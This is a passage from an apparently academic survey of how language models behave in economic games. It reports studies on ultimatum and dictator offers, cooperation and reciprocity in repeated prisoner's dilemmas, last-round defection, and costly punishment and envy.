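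DeepSeek-R1 weighs this advice in its written reasoning. In one example with 20 rupees, the reasoning mentions that real proposers often offer 30 to 50%, includes the remark that "the instructions here are pushing towards the rational choice", and goes back and forth many times before settling on 5 rupees.

Small additions to the prompt also changed the models' offers. The instructions began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this near the end raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by an estimated 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 21, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. With the repeated sentence, Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. Telling GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 that they already had 493 rupees reduced their offers by about 15 points. Wealth made no significant difference to the Indian participants' offers, and a proposer who wanted to reduce inequality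 should, if anything, give more when already richer.

### Offers above one half

Some models give most of the money away instead of splitting it evenly. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. For each combination, the researchers collected 50 answers along with the model's reasons.

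Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Araujo and Uhlig sort the behaviour into three modes: nearly selfish, human-like, and "altruistic", which means offering more than half. The same model can fall into different modes depending on its role. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, but recommended offering about 20% when advising a person facing an AI.

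Inequity aversion cannot explain an offer above one half. Once the shares are equal, giving away another point costs the proposer one point and leaves it two points further behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the change in value is

−1 − 2α,

which is positive only if α is below −½. Such a player would have to enjoy being behind, and enjoy it a great deal.

The models' stated reasons suggest a different motive, since many models describe refusal as the main danger and a large offer as the safest way to avoid it. Mistral 7B, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 so that the person would be likely to end up with something. This is bad advice, because very few responders would refuse half, but its purpose is to get money for the proposer. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the altruistic offers to the risk of refusal. They also warn that a model's stated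 reasons may not be what produced its offer.

If fear of refusal causes the very large offers, they should disappear in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90 to $99 out of $100 as an ultimatum proposer but often split the money evenly as a dictator. The model may instead have misread the ultimatum question and stated its own share, since a selfish proposer would keep $90 to $99. Polachek and colleagues later found that a version of the same model offered 2% under their instructions, which fits a selfish proposer better than an altruistic one.

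Very low offers can be mistakes too. Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much of the best achievable payoff each proposer lost, assuming that a person would accept no less than 25% and that an AI would accept no less than the minimum the same model had stated as a responder. Playing for itself, GPT-5 mini lost about 8% against an AI but 60% against a person, who would refuse many of its offers. Llama 3.3 70B lost 96% against an AI because it gave almost everything away. Neither model played the way a selfish player who understood people well would.

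Larger sums usually made the models less generous. Each tenfold increase reduced Llama 3.2 3B's offers by about 13 percentage points and DeepSeek's by about 5. Gemma 3 27B's offers rose by about 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed.

### What responders accept

A responder's choices are easier to interpret than a proposer's because a responder doesn't have to worry about being refused. Accepting every offer suggests self-interest, while refusing low offers could reflect inequity aversion, negative reciprocity or spite.

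*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α, the weight on being behind, from the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time. If that offer is a share s, Fehr and Schmidt's threshold formula rearranges to

α = s/(1 − 2s).

Araujo and Uhlig asked their six models directly for the lowest share they would accept. Applying the formula to the average answers gives the last column of the table. These values are rough because each average combines answers for different opponents and amounts.

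| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |

GPT-5 mini offers little and accepts almost anything, as a selfish player would if it expected others to be selfish too. Llama 3.3 70B also accepts low offers but makes much higher ones. This does not look like inequity aversion, since Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. It could come from placing little weight on its own payoff, or from caution as a proposer. Mistral 7B's very large α is probably due more to the formula than to the model, because the formula would treat a simple rule of insisting on half as an extreme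 aversion to being behind.

Four of the six models would, on average, accept less than 17% of the sum. People refuse offers below 20% about half the time, so these models are more tolerant of unfairness to themselves than many people. But the minimums that models state can change greatly with the sum. Araujo and Uhlig's estimates imply that Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself against another AI, would accept about 2% of $10 but insist on about 53% of $10,000. People, by contrast, become slightly less likely to refuse as the sum grows. A stated minimum is also only a prediction of what the model would refuse, because the model gives it without an actual offer to consider.

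Some refusals may be a response to the other player's intentions. Leng and Yuan tested for this by telling a model that its partner had just helped or harmed it, then letting it choose an outcome for both of them. Seven of the eight models, all except Mistral 7B, were more likely to help a partner who had helped them. Several models responded about as strongly when the partner had helped or harmed someone else, whereas people usually care more about how they themselves are treated.

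### Are models fairer than people?

There is a reasonable case that language models are fair and generous in one-shot games. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models divide money in dictator games, using ten neutral wordings of the same request. Most of the models typically split the money evenly, and when they didn't, they usually gave away more than half. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept the larger share more often than the others.

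Xie and colleagues estimated how much weight players give to themselves. They assumed that a player values an outcome at

U = [b·(own payoff)^r + (1 − b)·(partner's payoff)^r]^(1/r),

where b = 1 is pure selfishness and b = 0 is pure selflessness. Across their games, the chatbots' choices fitted b = 0.5 best, while people's fitted b = 0.6. This held for both r = 1 and r = ½, but the two results do not mean the same thing. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, every division of $100 has a value of 50, so a dictator who keeps everything fits as well as one who gives half. With r = ½, an even split is still worth 50 but keeping everything is worth only 25. Only the second version tests for fairness in the dictator game.

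The chatbots' answers also varied much less than people's, but this does not show that the models lack a motive. Fifty answers from one model are more like one person answering fifty times than fifty people answering once, and a single person with a β above one half would give half every time.

A more serious problem is that half may be a default answer. It is easy to calculate, hard to criticise and common in human writing about sharing. If a model gave half because it cared about the other player, irrelevant details should not change the amount. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. In Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees every time, but exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees,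 an exception that concern for others would not easily explain.

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku were less erratic, staying close to an even split throughout Einwiller and colleagues' tests. But in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) studied seven economic tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games, and found that the pattern of a model's choices under some wordings was often a poor guide to its choices under others, even when the payoffs were identical. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others.

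Experiments on one model's activations suggest that its behaviour in different games depends partly on a shared internal mechanism. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46% as a dictator by default and 22% when told to be selfish. They derived a direction from the difference between the model's activations under generous and selfish instructions. Pushing the activations towards generosity, with no such instruction in the prompt, raised dictator gifts, ultimatum offers and the minimum the model would accept as a responder, while pushing the other way lowered all three. The direction could equally represent concern for the other player or the idea of a fair answer.

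It is also unclear whether a model gives anything up when it gives away points that it cannot spend. Leng and Yuan varied the stated value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000 and found little change in the models' choices, as one might expect if the models did not value the money. But larger stakes often change people's behaviour little too, so this result does not settle the question.

Araujo and Uhlig's comparison between playing and advising is more informative, because a user could lose money by following bad advice. On average, the models recommended lower offers to users than they made themselves, by 13 percentage points for DeepSeek, 10 for GPT-5 mini, 5 for Llama 3.2 3B and 72 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma and Mistral showed no clear difference. If Llama 3.3 70B's generosity came from concern for the other player, it should not have shrunk so much when the user was paying. The model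 may instead have treated its own share as worthless and the user's as worth protecting, which is closer to the habits of a helpful assistant than to human generosity.

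## Reciprocity and cooperation in repeated games

In a repeated game, each player can respond to the other's past behavior. In the largest study of such games, nearly all the models were more likely to cooperate after a partner had cooperated, as people are, but they differed greatly in how often they cooperated overall. It is harder to tell whether a model values cooperation for its own sake or cooperates to earn more points later. The last round offers the best clue, because cooperating then cannot earn points in future rounds.

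### How often models cooperate

Affonso, who published that study in April 2026, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt includes the number of rounds.

Across the ten cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, with the other models in between. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot dilemmas, but that is a loose comparison because people behave differently when they keep the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. The larger Claude models cooperated more than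 people with a fixed partner did, and most of the other models cooperated less.

Affonso found opposite trends in cooperation at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. The larger models follow these trends less closely. Cooperation rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for its successor, GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

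Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates, but this is true mainly of Anthropic, whose four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's, so knowing that either company made a model doesn't help much in predicting how much it will cooperate.

### Responding to the other player

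A player's overall cooperation rate depends on its opponents' behaviour as well as its own tendencies, so Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated just after the other player had cooperated, and how often just after the other player had defected. The table shows eight of the 25 models.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
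| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what the other player did. Of the 25 models, 24 cooperated more often after the other player cooperated than after the other player defected, although for GPT-5 Nano the difference was only about one percentage point.

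Llama 3.3 70B is the exception. Affonso could not determine whether its reversed pattern came from contrarian reasoning or was a side effect of post-training. The experiment's design might also explain the pattern. The figures pool ten games, including one about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, where it makes sense to do the opposite of what others do. The letter that stood for cooperation could change between rounds, which might have confused a weaker model. General hostility to other players is not a good explanation, because the same model was fairly trusting in the trust games.

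These conditional rates also show that some of the differences in overall cooperation come from the opponents. The nine larger models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. The other 16 models played against these and against one another. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in about 72% of the rounds it could respond to, while Claude Haiku 4.5's did so in about 50%. If Opus had kept the same conditional rates but met cooperation half the time, it would have cooperated in

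0.5 × 92.8% + 0.5 × 4.5% ≈ 49%

of those rounds, compared with 37% for Haiku. The gap between the two models would then be about 12 percentage points instead of 32. Some of this is Opus's own doing, since a cooperative player gets more cooperation out of tit-for-tat, but much of the apparent difference in character is a difference in company.

### Grudges and forgiveness

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperate just after the other player defects. A strict tit-for-tat player never does either, but it holds no grudge, since it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. Distinguishing the two requires a game in which the other player defects once and then returns to cooperating.

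Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. When a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the rest. This result held under almost every wording the researchers tried.

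GPT-4's refusal to forgive looks like resentment, but a selfish player with no interest in revenge would also defect. The scripted partner cooperates after the first round whatever GPT-4 does, so GPT-4 earns 10 points a round by defecting and would earn only 8 by forgiving. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would behave, it defected in every round, which earns the most points.

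Another change to the prompt gives some reason to think that points were not the only influence on GPT-4's choices. When the researchers mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection. People do this too, and they similarly reject fewer low offers when a random device generates the offers. GPT-4's response may have depended on whether the defection was deliberate, or the remark about mistakes may have served as a hint to be lenient.

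### What happens in the last round

A selfish player can have good reason to return cooperation. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat in the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators earn 3 points each. Over ten rounds, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points. One who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 27 + 5 = 32.

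For nine rounds, a selfish player who expects tit-for-tat behaves exactly like one who values cooperation. They differ only in the tenth, when defecting earns 2 more points and the partner can no longer retaliate. Like the test for instrumental power-seeking, this round checks whether a behaviour continues once it is no longer useful. Among people, cooperation falls to between 10 and 20% by the end. Affonso's models differed sharply in whether they kept cooperating.

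| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro seems to cooperate to protect its reputation while that reputation is still useful. Claude Opus 4.6 played the last round much like the one before. Its 57% cooperation rate includes games against opponents that had been defecting, and it nearly always defected against those, so the figure does not mean that it was undecided about cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation dropped in the last round, so this persistence is not common to all of Anthropic's larger models.

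The last round also distorts the conditional rates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but one in nine of those cases came in the last round, when it always defected. Without that round, its rate would be roughly 87%, nearly as high as the Claude models' rates.

Affonso suggests that the most persistent Claude models may value cooperation for itself. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who cooperates in the last round with a partner expected to cooperate must have a β above 0.4, as in the one-shot game. The models' written reasoning fits this suggestion. The Claude models refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10, while the Gemini 3 models switch from words like "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". But as with the reasons given for ultimatum offers, these words may not reflect what produced the choice.

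The frontier results also come from few games. Each of these models played each game against each scripted opponent only once, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 72 games in the cooperation category. Its change in cooperation between rounds 9 and 10 amounts to a single game. The 95% confidence interval for its overall cooperation rate runs from about 64% to 79%, so the ranking of the four larger Claude models means very little. The contrast with Gemini 3 Pro is much too large to be due to the small sample, since Gemini defected in the last round of all 61 of its games.

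### Does the model notice the end?

Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game. Defecting in the last round takes little backward reasoning, because a player only has to notice that no rounds are left. Still, some models seem not to take this into account. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or respond to different probabilities that the game would continue.

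In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in public goods games. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one, but they did not start defecting in the final round, even when the prompt identified it. Teo suggests that the models recognise the type of game and retrieve a suitable way to play, without working out the best move in each round. If so, a model that cooperates to the end may be repeating a learned pattern of play.

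de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide stronger evidence about more recent models. In October 2026 they reported on Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, each of which played 180 games of 20 rounds against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often overlooking defection. Others were extortionate, exploiting cooperation often while cooperating just enough to keep it coming. The researchers also told the models whether the partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none, and showed them a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round.

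The three models cooperated at almost the same overall rate, between 52% and 57%. But in the last round with generous partners, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, Gemini cooperated more when the partner's expressions had been friendly. An average rate can therefore miss the difference that matters most for judging motives.

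De Melo and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the payoffs by having them play a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time, so their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may be partly due to confusion. The newer models cooperated every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner but 18% with an extortionate one, so they were not simply choosing whichever option sounded nicer.

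Gemini's behaviour is hard to reconcile with pure self-interest. Defecting in the last round earned more points whatever the partner was like, so a selfish player would have ignored the partner's reputation. Gemini seems to have rewarded partners with good reputations. Yet in Affonso's games, which included no descriptions of partners, Gemini 3 Pro defected in every last round. Either Gemini has a concern for deserving partners that it can act on only when it has information about them, or its behaviour follows whatever social cues the prompt contains.

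Claude's result is more consistent between the two studies, but it could reflect either a concern for fairness or simple rule-following. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, Claude sometimes described itself as following tit-for-tat. A player who follows that rule to the end will cooperate in the last round with a partner who has just cooperated, whether or not it cares about the partner. Researchers could test between the two explanations by making defection in the last round much more profitable. A player weighing its own points against fairness should defect once the gain is large enough, while one only following the rule should still cooperate.

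### The prospect of meeting again

Researchers can also test why players cooperate by changing whether they will meet again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated about half as often when their partners were shuffled, presumably in part because cooperation with a stranger is less likely to be returned. The language models showed little or no such decrease. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both arrangements, and the largest decrease was in a Gemma model, from 93% to 88%. A Phi model cooperated more with shuffled partners, at 50% compared with 28%.

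A selfish player should respond to this change at least as much as people do. These models did not respond to it, so they were probably not cooperating to protect a reputation. This does not show that they were kind, because a model that always cooperates, regardless of who the partner is or what happens next, may not be weighing outcomes at all.

The opposite problem arises when players do not know how long the game will last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know the game had 15 rounds cooperated about 89 to 95% of the time through the last round. A selfish player who thinks the game might continue also has reason to cooperate, so we can infer little about motive from these rates. The paper's first version compared the models with a selfish player who knows when the game will end, and the second version corrected this.

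### Writing a strategy instead of playing

Other researchers ask models to write complete strategies in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Francisco León Zúñiga Bolívar had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model then turned its strategies into computer programs, which played one another for 1,000 rounds. A simulated population of 12 players, four with each attitude, then evolved by copying successful players until only one attitude was left.

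The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative result, with cooperation taking over in 70% of runs under one prompt style, but OpenAI's small GPT-5 models ranked lowest in Affonso's study. The two studies used different model versions and different measures. Affonso counted a model's own choices, while Zúñiga Bolívar had the model write strategies for all the attitudes and then measured which attitude succeeded.

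Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026) applied the method to four Chinese models and used a single model to turn all the strategies into programs. Qwen3-Max wrote the most hostile strategies, but its population was the least aggressive. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated, earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones, and took over in only 1% of runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated more than a quarter of the time with cooperative opponents, did better as a result, and took over in 9% of runs. These experiments show a good deal about how well a model can write strategies, but little about what it would choose for itself.

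Zúñiga Bolívar also found that the Chinese models differed more from one another than, on average, from Western ones. Aggressive strategies took over in an average of 5.0% of runs in both groups. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the individual laboratory matters more than the country, which fits Affonso's conclusion that the developer is the best predictor. However, the study included only one model from each Chinese laboratory, so it cannot show whether models from the same laboratory play alike.

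### Similar text, different players

Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, yet GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 are 70 percentage points apart in cooperation. We would not expect such a large gap if models only absorbed the average cooperativeness of the people who wrote their training text. Something other than the shared text must have a large effect on how much a model cooperates.

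Reasoning before each choice does not seem to explain the divergence between models. Affonso tested two models with and without reasoning, and the results barely changed (39.3% and 39.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 26.5% and 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Affonso attributes the divergence mainly to post-training, because the models differ much less in games of coordination and strategic skill, which depend on knowledge they could all have learned from the same text. This is plausible, but it is inferred from finished models, which also differ in size and in the details of their training text. Comparing a single model before and after post-training would be a better test.

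The divergence is consistent with the persona-inheritance account, in which human text supplies many characters and post-training selects among them. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, found some support for the claim that text supplies many characters. They prompted GPT-3.5 with cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish personas, and the model could to some extent play accordingly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative personas showed some signs of returning cooperation. But the account would have fitted equally well if every model had cooperated 70% of the time, or if none had.

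Of the 25 models, 24 cooperated more after the other player cooperated than after it defected, as one would expect if they had inherited reciprocity from human writing. But tit-for-tat is also the most famous strategy for this game, having won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, and a model trained on text about the game will have learned that it works. The models may have inherited advice about the prisoner's dilemma rather than a motive to return kindness.

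A wish of that kind should also affect how a model plays other games, but the evidence for this is mixed. On an index of trust from 0 to 1, based on the trust games, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66, in line with their cooperation rates. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59, although it cooperated only a fifth of the time. In bargaining games where players demanded shares of 100 points and got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100, the models' demands ranged from 32 to 51 points, and the cooperative models did not demand less. This is weak evidence either way, since demanding about half is sensible for selfish and fair players alike.

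Gemini 3 Flash was seven times as cooperative as Gemini 2.0 Flash, while GPT-5 Mini was less than half as cooperative as GPT-4o Mini. Human writing did not change nearly that much between versions, which is a further reason to doubt that the text alone determines how much models cooperate. Such rapid change also limits how far these results can be extended, because a new version from the same developer could play quite differently. Akata and colleagues' findings describe models from 2023 and earlier, and even the experiments that de Melo and colleagues published in October 2026 used models released before the middle of that year.

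## Punishment, envy and spite

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can retaliate only by defecting, which also earns more points, so revenge and selfishness often look the same. Other games separate the two by making players give up points to lower someone else's score. A player who does this may still be punishing a wrongdoer, trying to catch up with someone who is ahead, or acting out of spite, which means harming someone who has done nothing wrong and gaining nothing by it.

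Many models punish readily, often more than people do. Some also give up points to get ahead of a rival when the prompt describes a contest. There is no clear evidence of spite. The closest evidence comes from fairly small models, which may have misunderstood the task.

### Paying to punish an unfair split

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied punishment in *Outraged AI* by offering it to a bystander who had lost nothing. They tested 1,017 people and four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. An observer with 10 points could then give up a set number of them to wipe out all of the divider's points. The splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10 and the number given up from 0 to 9, which makes 60 combinations. The other players were new each time, so the observer had no reputation to protect.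 Each model played 1,017 characters, each with one human participant's age, gender and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

All four models punished more than people did. Liu and colleagues express the difference in odds, meaning the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing. Compared with people's, the odds were about 12 times as high for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. To give a sense of scale, where half of people punish, odds 12 times as high mean punishing 92% of the time. (The ratio printed for DeepSeek-V3 does not match the coefficient it should follow from.)

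People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models accepted a 15–15 split but almost always punished a 16–14 split, and greater unfairness made little further difference. The price also affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two, but less so than people. People responded to the price even though their points were worth only 0.01 yuan each, so punishing cost them less than a tenth of a yuan.

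The jump in punishment at 16–14 suggests that the main motive isn't a dislike of being behind. The observer has 10 points, so before any punishment it is 5 points behind the divider after an equal split and 6 behind after a 16–14 split. An observer who mainly minded being behind would have nearly as much reason to punish the equal split. A wish for equal outcomes doesn't seem to explain the models' behaviour either, since punishing a 16–14 split leaves the divider with nothing and the other player with 14.

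The game also happens to test for spite. In some cases, the split was equal and the observer could destroy 15 of the divider's points without giving up anything. A spiteful observer would have done so, but the models generally left fair dividers alone. The best explanation for their punishments is that they react to unfair conduct or follow a simple rule that unfairness deserves punishment.

Liu and colleagues argue that something like emotion guides the models' choices. In the main experiment, people and models rated their feelings after seeing each split. When the researchers removed this question, both punished less, and three of the four models changed more than people did. The researchers conclude that the link between emotion and punishment was not merely a pattern inherited from training text. This conclusion goes too far, because people in human writing often express outrage before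 they retaliate, and a model that had learned this pattern would also punish more after reporting outrage.

Models differ in how readily they punish. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) reports another third-party punishment experiment, in which GPT models punished very unfair splits more than people did. DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the cost of punishing, while Qwen 2.5 seldom punished, whatever the split or the cost. Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning models enforced norms less than other models.

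Some models are more punitive than people, which is odd if they inherited their punitiveness from people. One possible reason is that models learn from what people write, and people can condemn unfairness in writing without giving up any money. They probably write that cheats deserve punishment much more often than they pay to punish one. As Liu and colleagues note, models also have no real stakes, which gives them less reason to hold back.

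### Whom models punish in groups

Punishment can be useful in a public goods game because players may contribute more if they fear it. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, allowing punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 of 20 tokens. But the punisher pays while the whole group benefits, so a selfish player would rather let someone else punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

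Bin Tareaf had groups of four copies of the same model play ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could give up 1 point to take 3 from another player. With the median model, at least one player punished another in 97% of runs. Each run gave four players ten chances each to punish, so the amount of punishment is more informative than this percentage. The median amount given up to punish others was 2.5 points per player per round, which takes 7.5 points from them. The average player would therefore lose 10 points a round, 2.5 by punishing others and 7.5 by being punished. Full cooperation adds only 12 points per player, so punishment on this scale would use up most of that gain.

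Punishment did not make these groups more cooperative. Bin Tareaf could compare final-round contributions with and without punishment for nine models. In four of them, contributions were significantly lower with punishment, by up to 53% of the points each player started the round with. Models that spent more on punishment also tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Causation could run in either direction, since a group whose cooperation is collapsing has more free riders to punish.

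Two models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, never paid to punish anyone, perhaps because their groups had no free riders rather than out of mercy. In the game without punishment, Qwen3 8B's players contributed everything and Qwen3 14B's contributed half, in both the first and last rounds.

Who gets punished is better evidence of motive than how much punishment is given. Teo measured who was punished in groups of Qwen 2.5 models, using the same price of 1 token for every 3 destroyed. The table shows how punishment varied with the target's contribution. A positive number means that players who contributed more were punished more.

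| Model size (parameters) | All rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 |

People sometimes punish high contributors too, which economists call antisocial punishment, and they do so more in some societies than in others. It can be revenge by free riders against the cooperators who punished them. Revenge cannot explain the first-round results for the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models, because nobody had yet punished anyone. Models of every size also retaliated little in later rounds. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was always between −0.13 and 0.12.

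Envy doesn't explain the pattern either, because generous players end a round with fewer tokens than the others. In an example from Teo's prompts, the model contributes 10 tokens and the other three players contribute 14, 8 and 11. Each player then receives 17.2 tokens from the pool. The most generous player finishes with 23.2 tokens, the model with 27.2, and the least generous player with 29.2. A player who minded being behind or wanted to finish first would punish the player with 29.2. A model that punishes the most generous player spends its own tokens to take tokens from the player who already has the fewest.

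If a model did this deliberately in the first round, it would come close to the strict definition of spite. A simpler explanation is confusion. The prompt lists each player's contribution and then asks for a number for each player, so a model might match larger numbers with larger contributions. It might also mistake the points for a reward, especially in one version that says only "assign points" before explaining what they do. Researchers could check this by adding an otherwise identical game in which each point gives the other player 3 tokens. If a model assigned the same numbers in both games, its choices would show neither spite nor kindness.

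The pattern is also unstable, which counts against a motive. The 7-billion model targeted low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game, and the largest model targeted low contributors throughout. Teo adds that the results changed substantially with the wording of the punishment option and describes them as a secondary observation that needs replication.

As in Bin Tareaf's games, punishment did not increase contributions. At every model size, final-round contributions were lower with punishment, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Teo also tried calling the punishment a deduction, a fee or points, without changing the payoffs. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment", but no label produced the highest or lowest contributions in every model.

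### Giving up points to get ahead

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, envy is a high α, meaning a strong dislike of being behind. Estimates of models' inequity aversion are inconsistent. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimated Gemma's α at about 0.45 and its β, the aversion to being ahead, at about 0.54. Fehr and Schmidt assume the reverse about people, that aversion to being behind is the stronger of the two. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models preferred equal splits and were more averse to inequality than people typically are, but they could change these preferences by rewording the prompt.

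In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for envy more directly. They told each of eight models that it was playing against another model and asked it to choose one of four options. The table shows one version of the game.

| Option | Model's points | Rival's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

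After the model made its choice, the researchers told it whether it was ahead or behind, and whether by a large or small margin. It could then change its answer. Finally, they showed it a choice the rival had supposedly made and gave it another chance to change.

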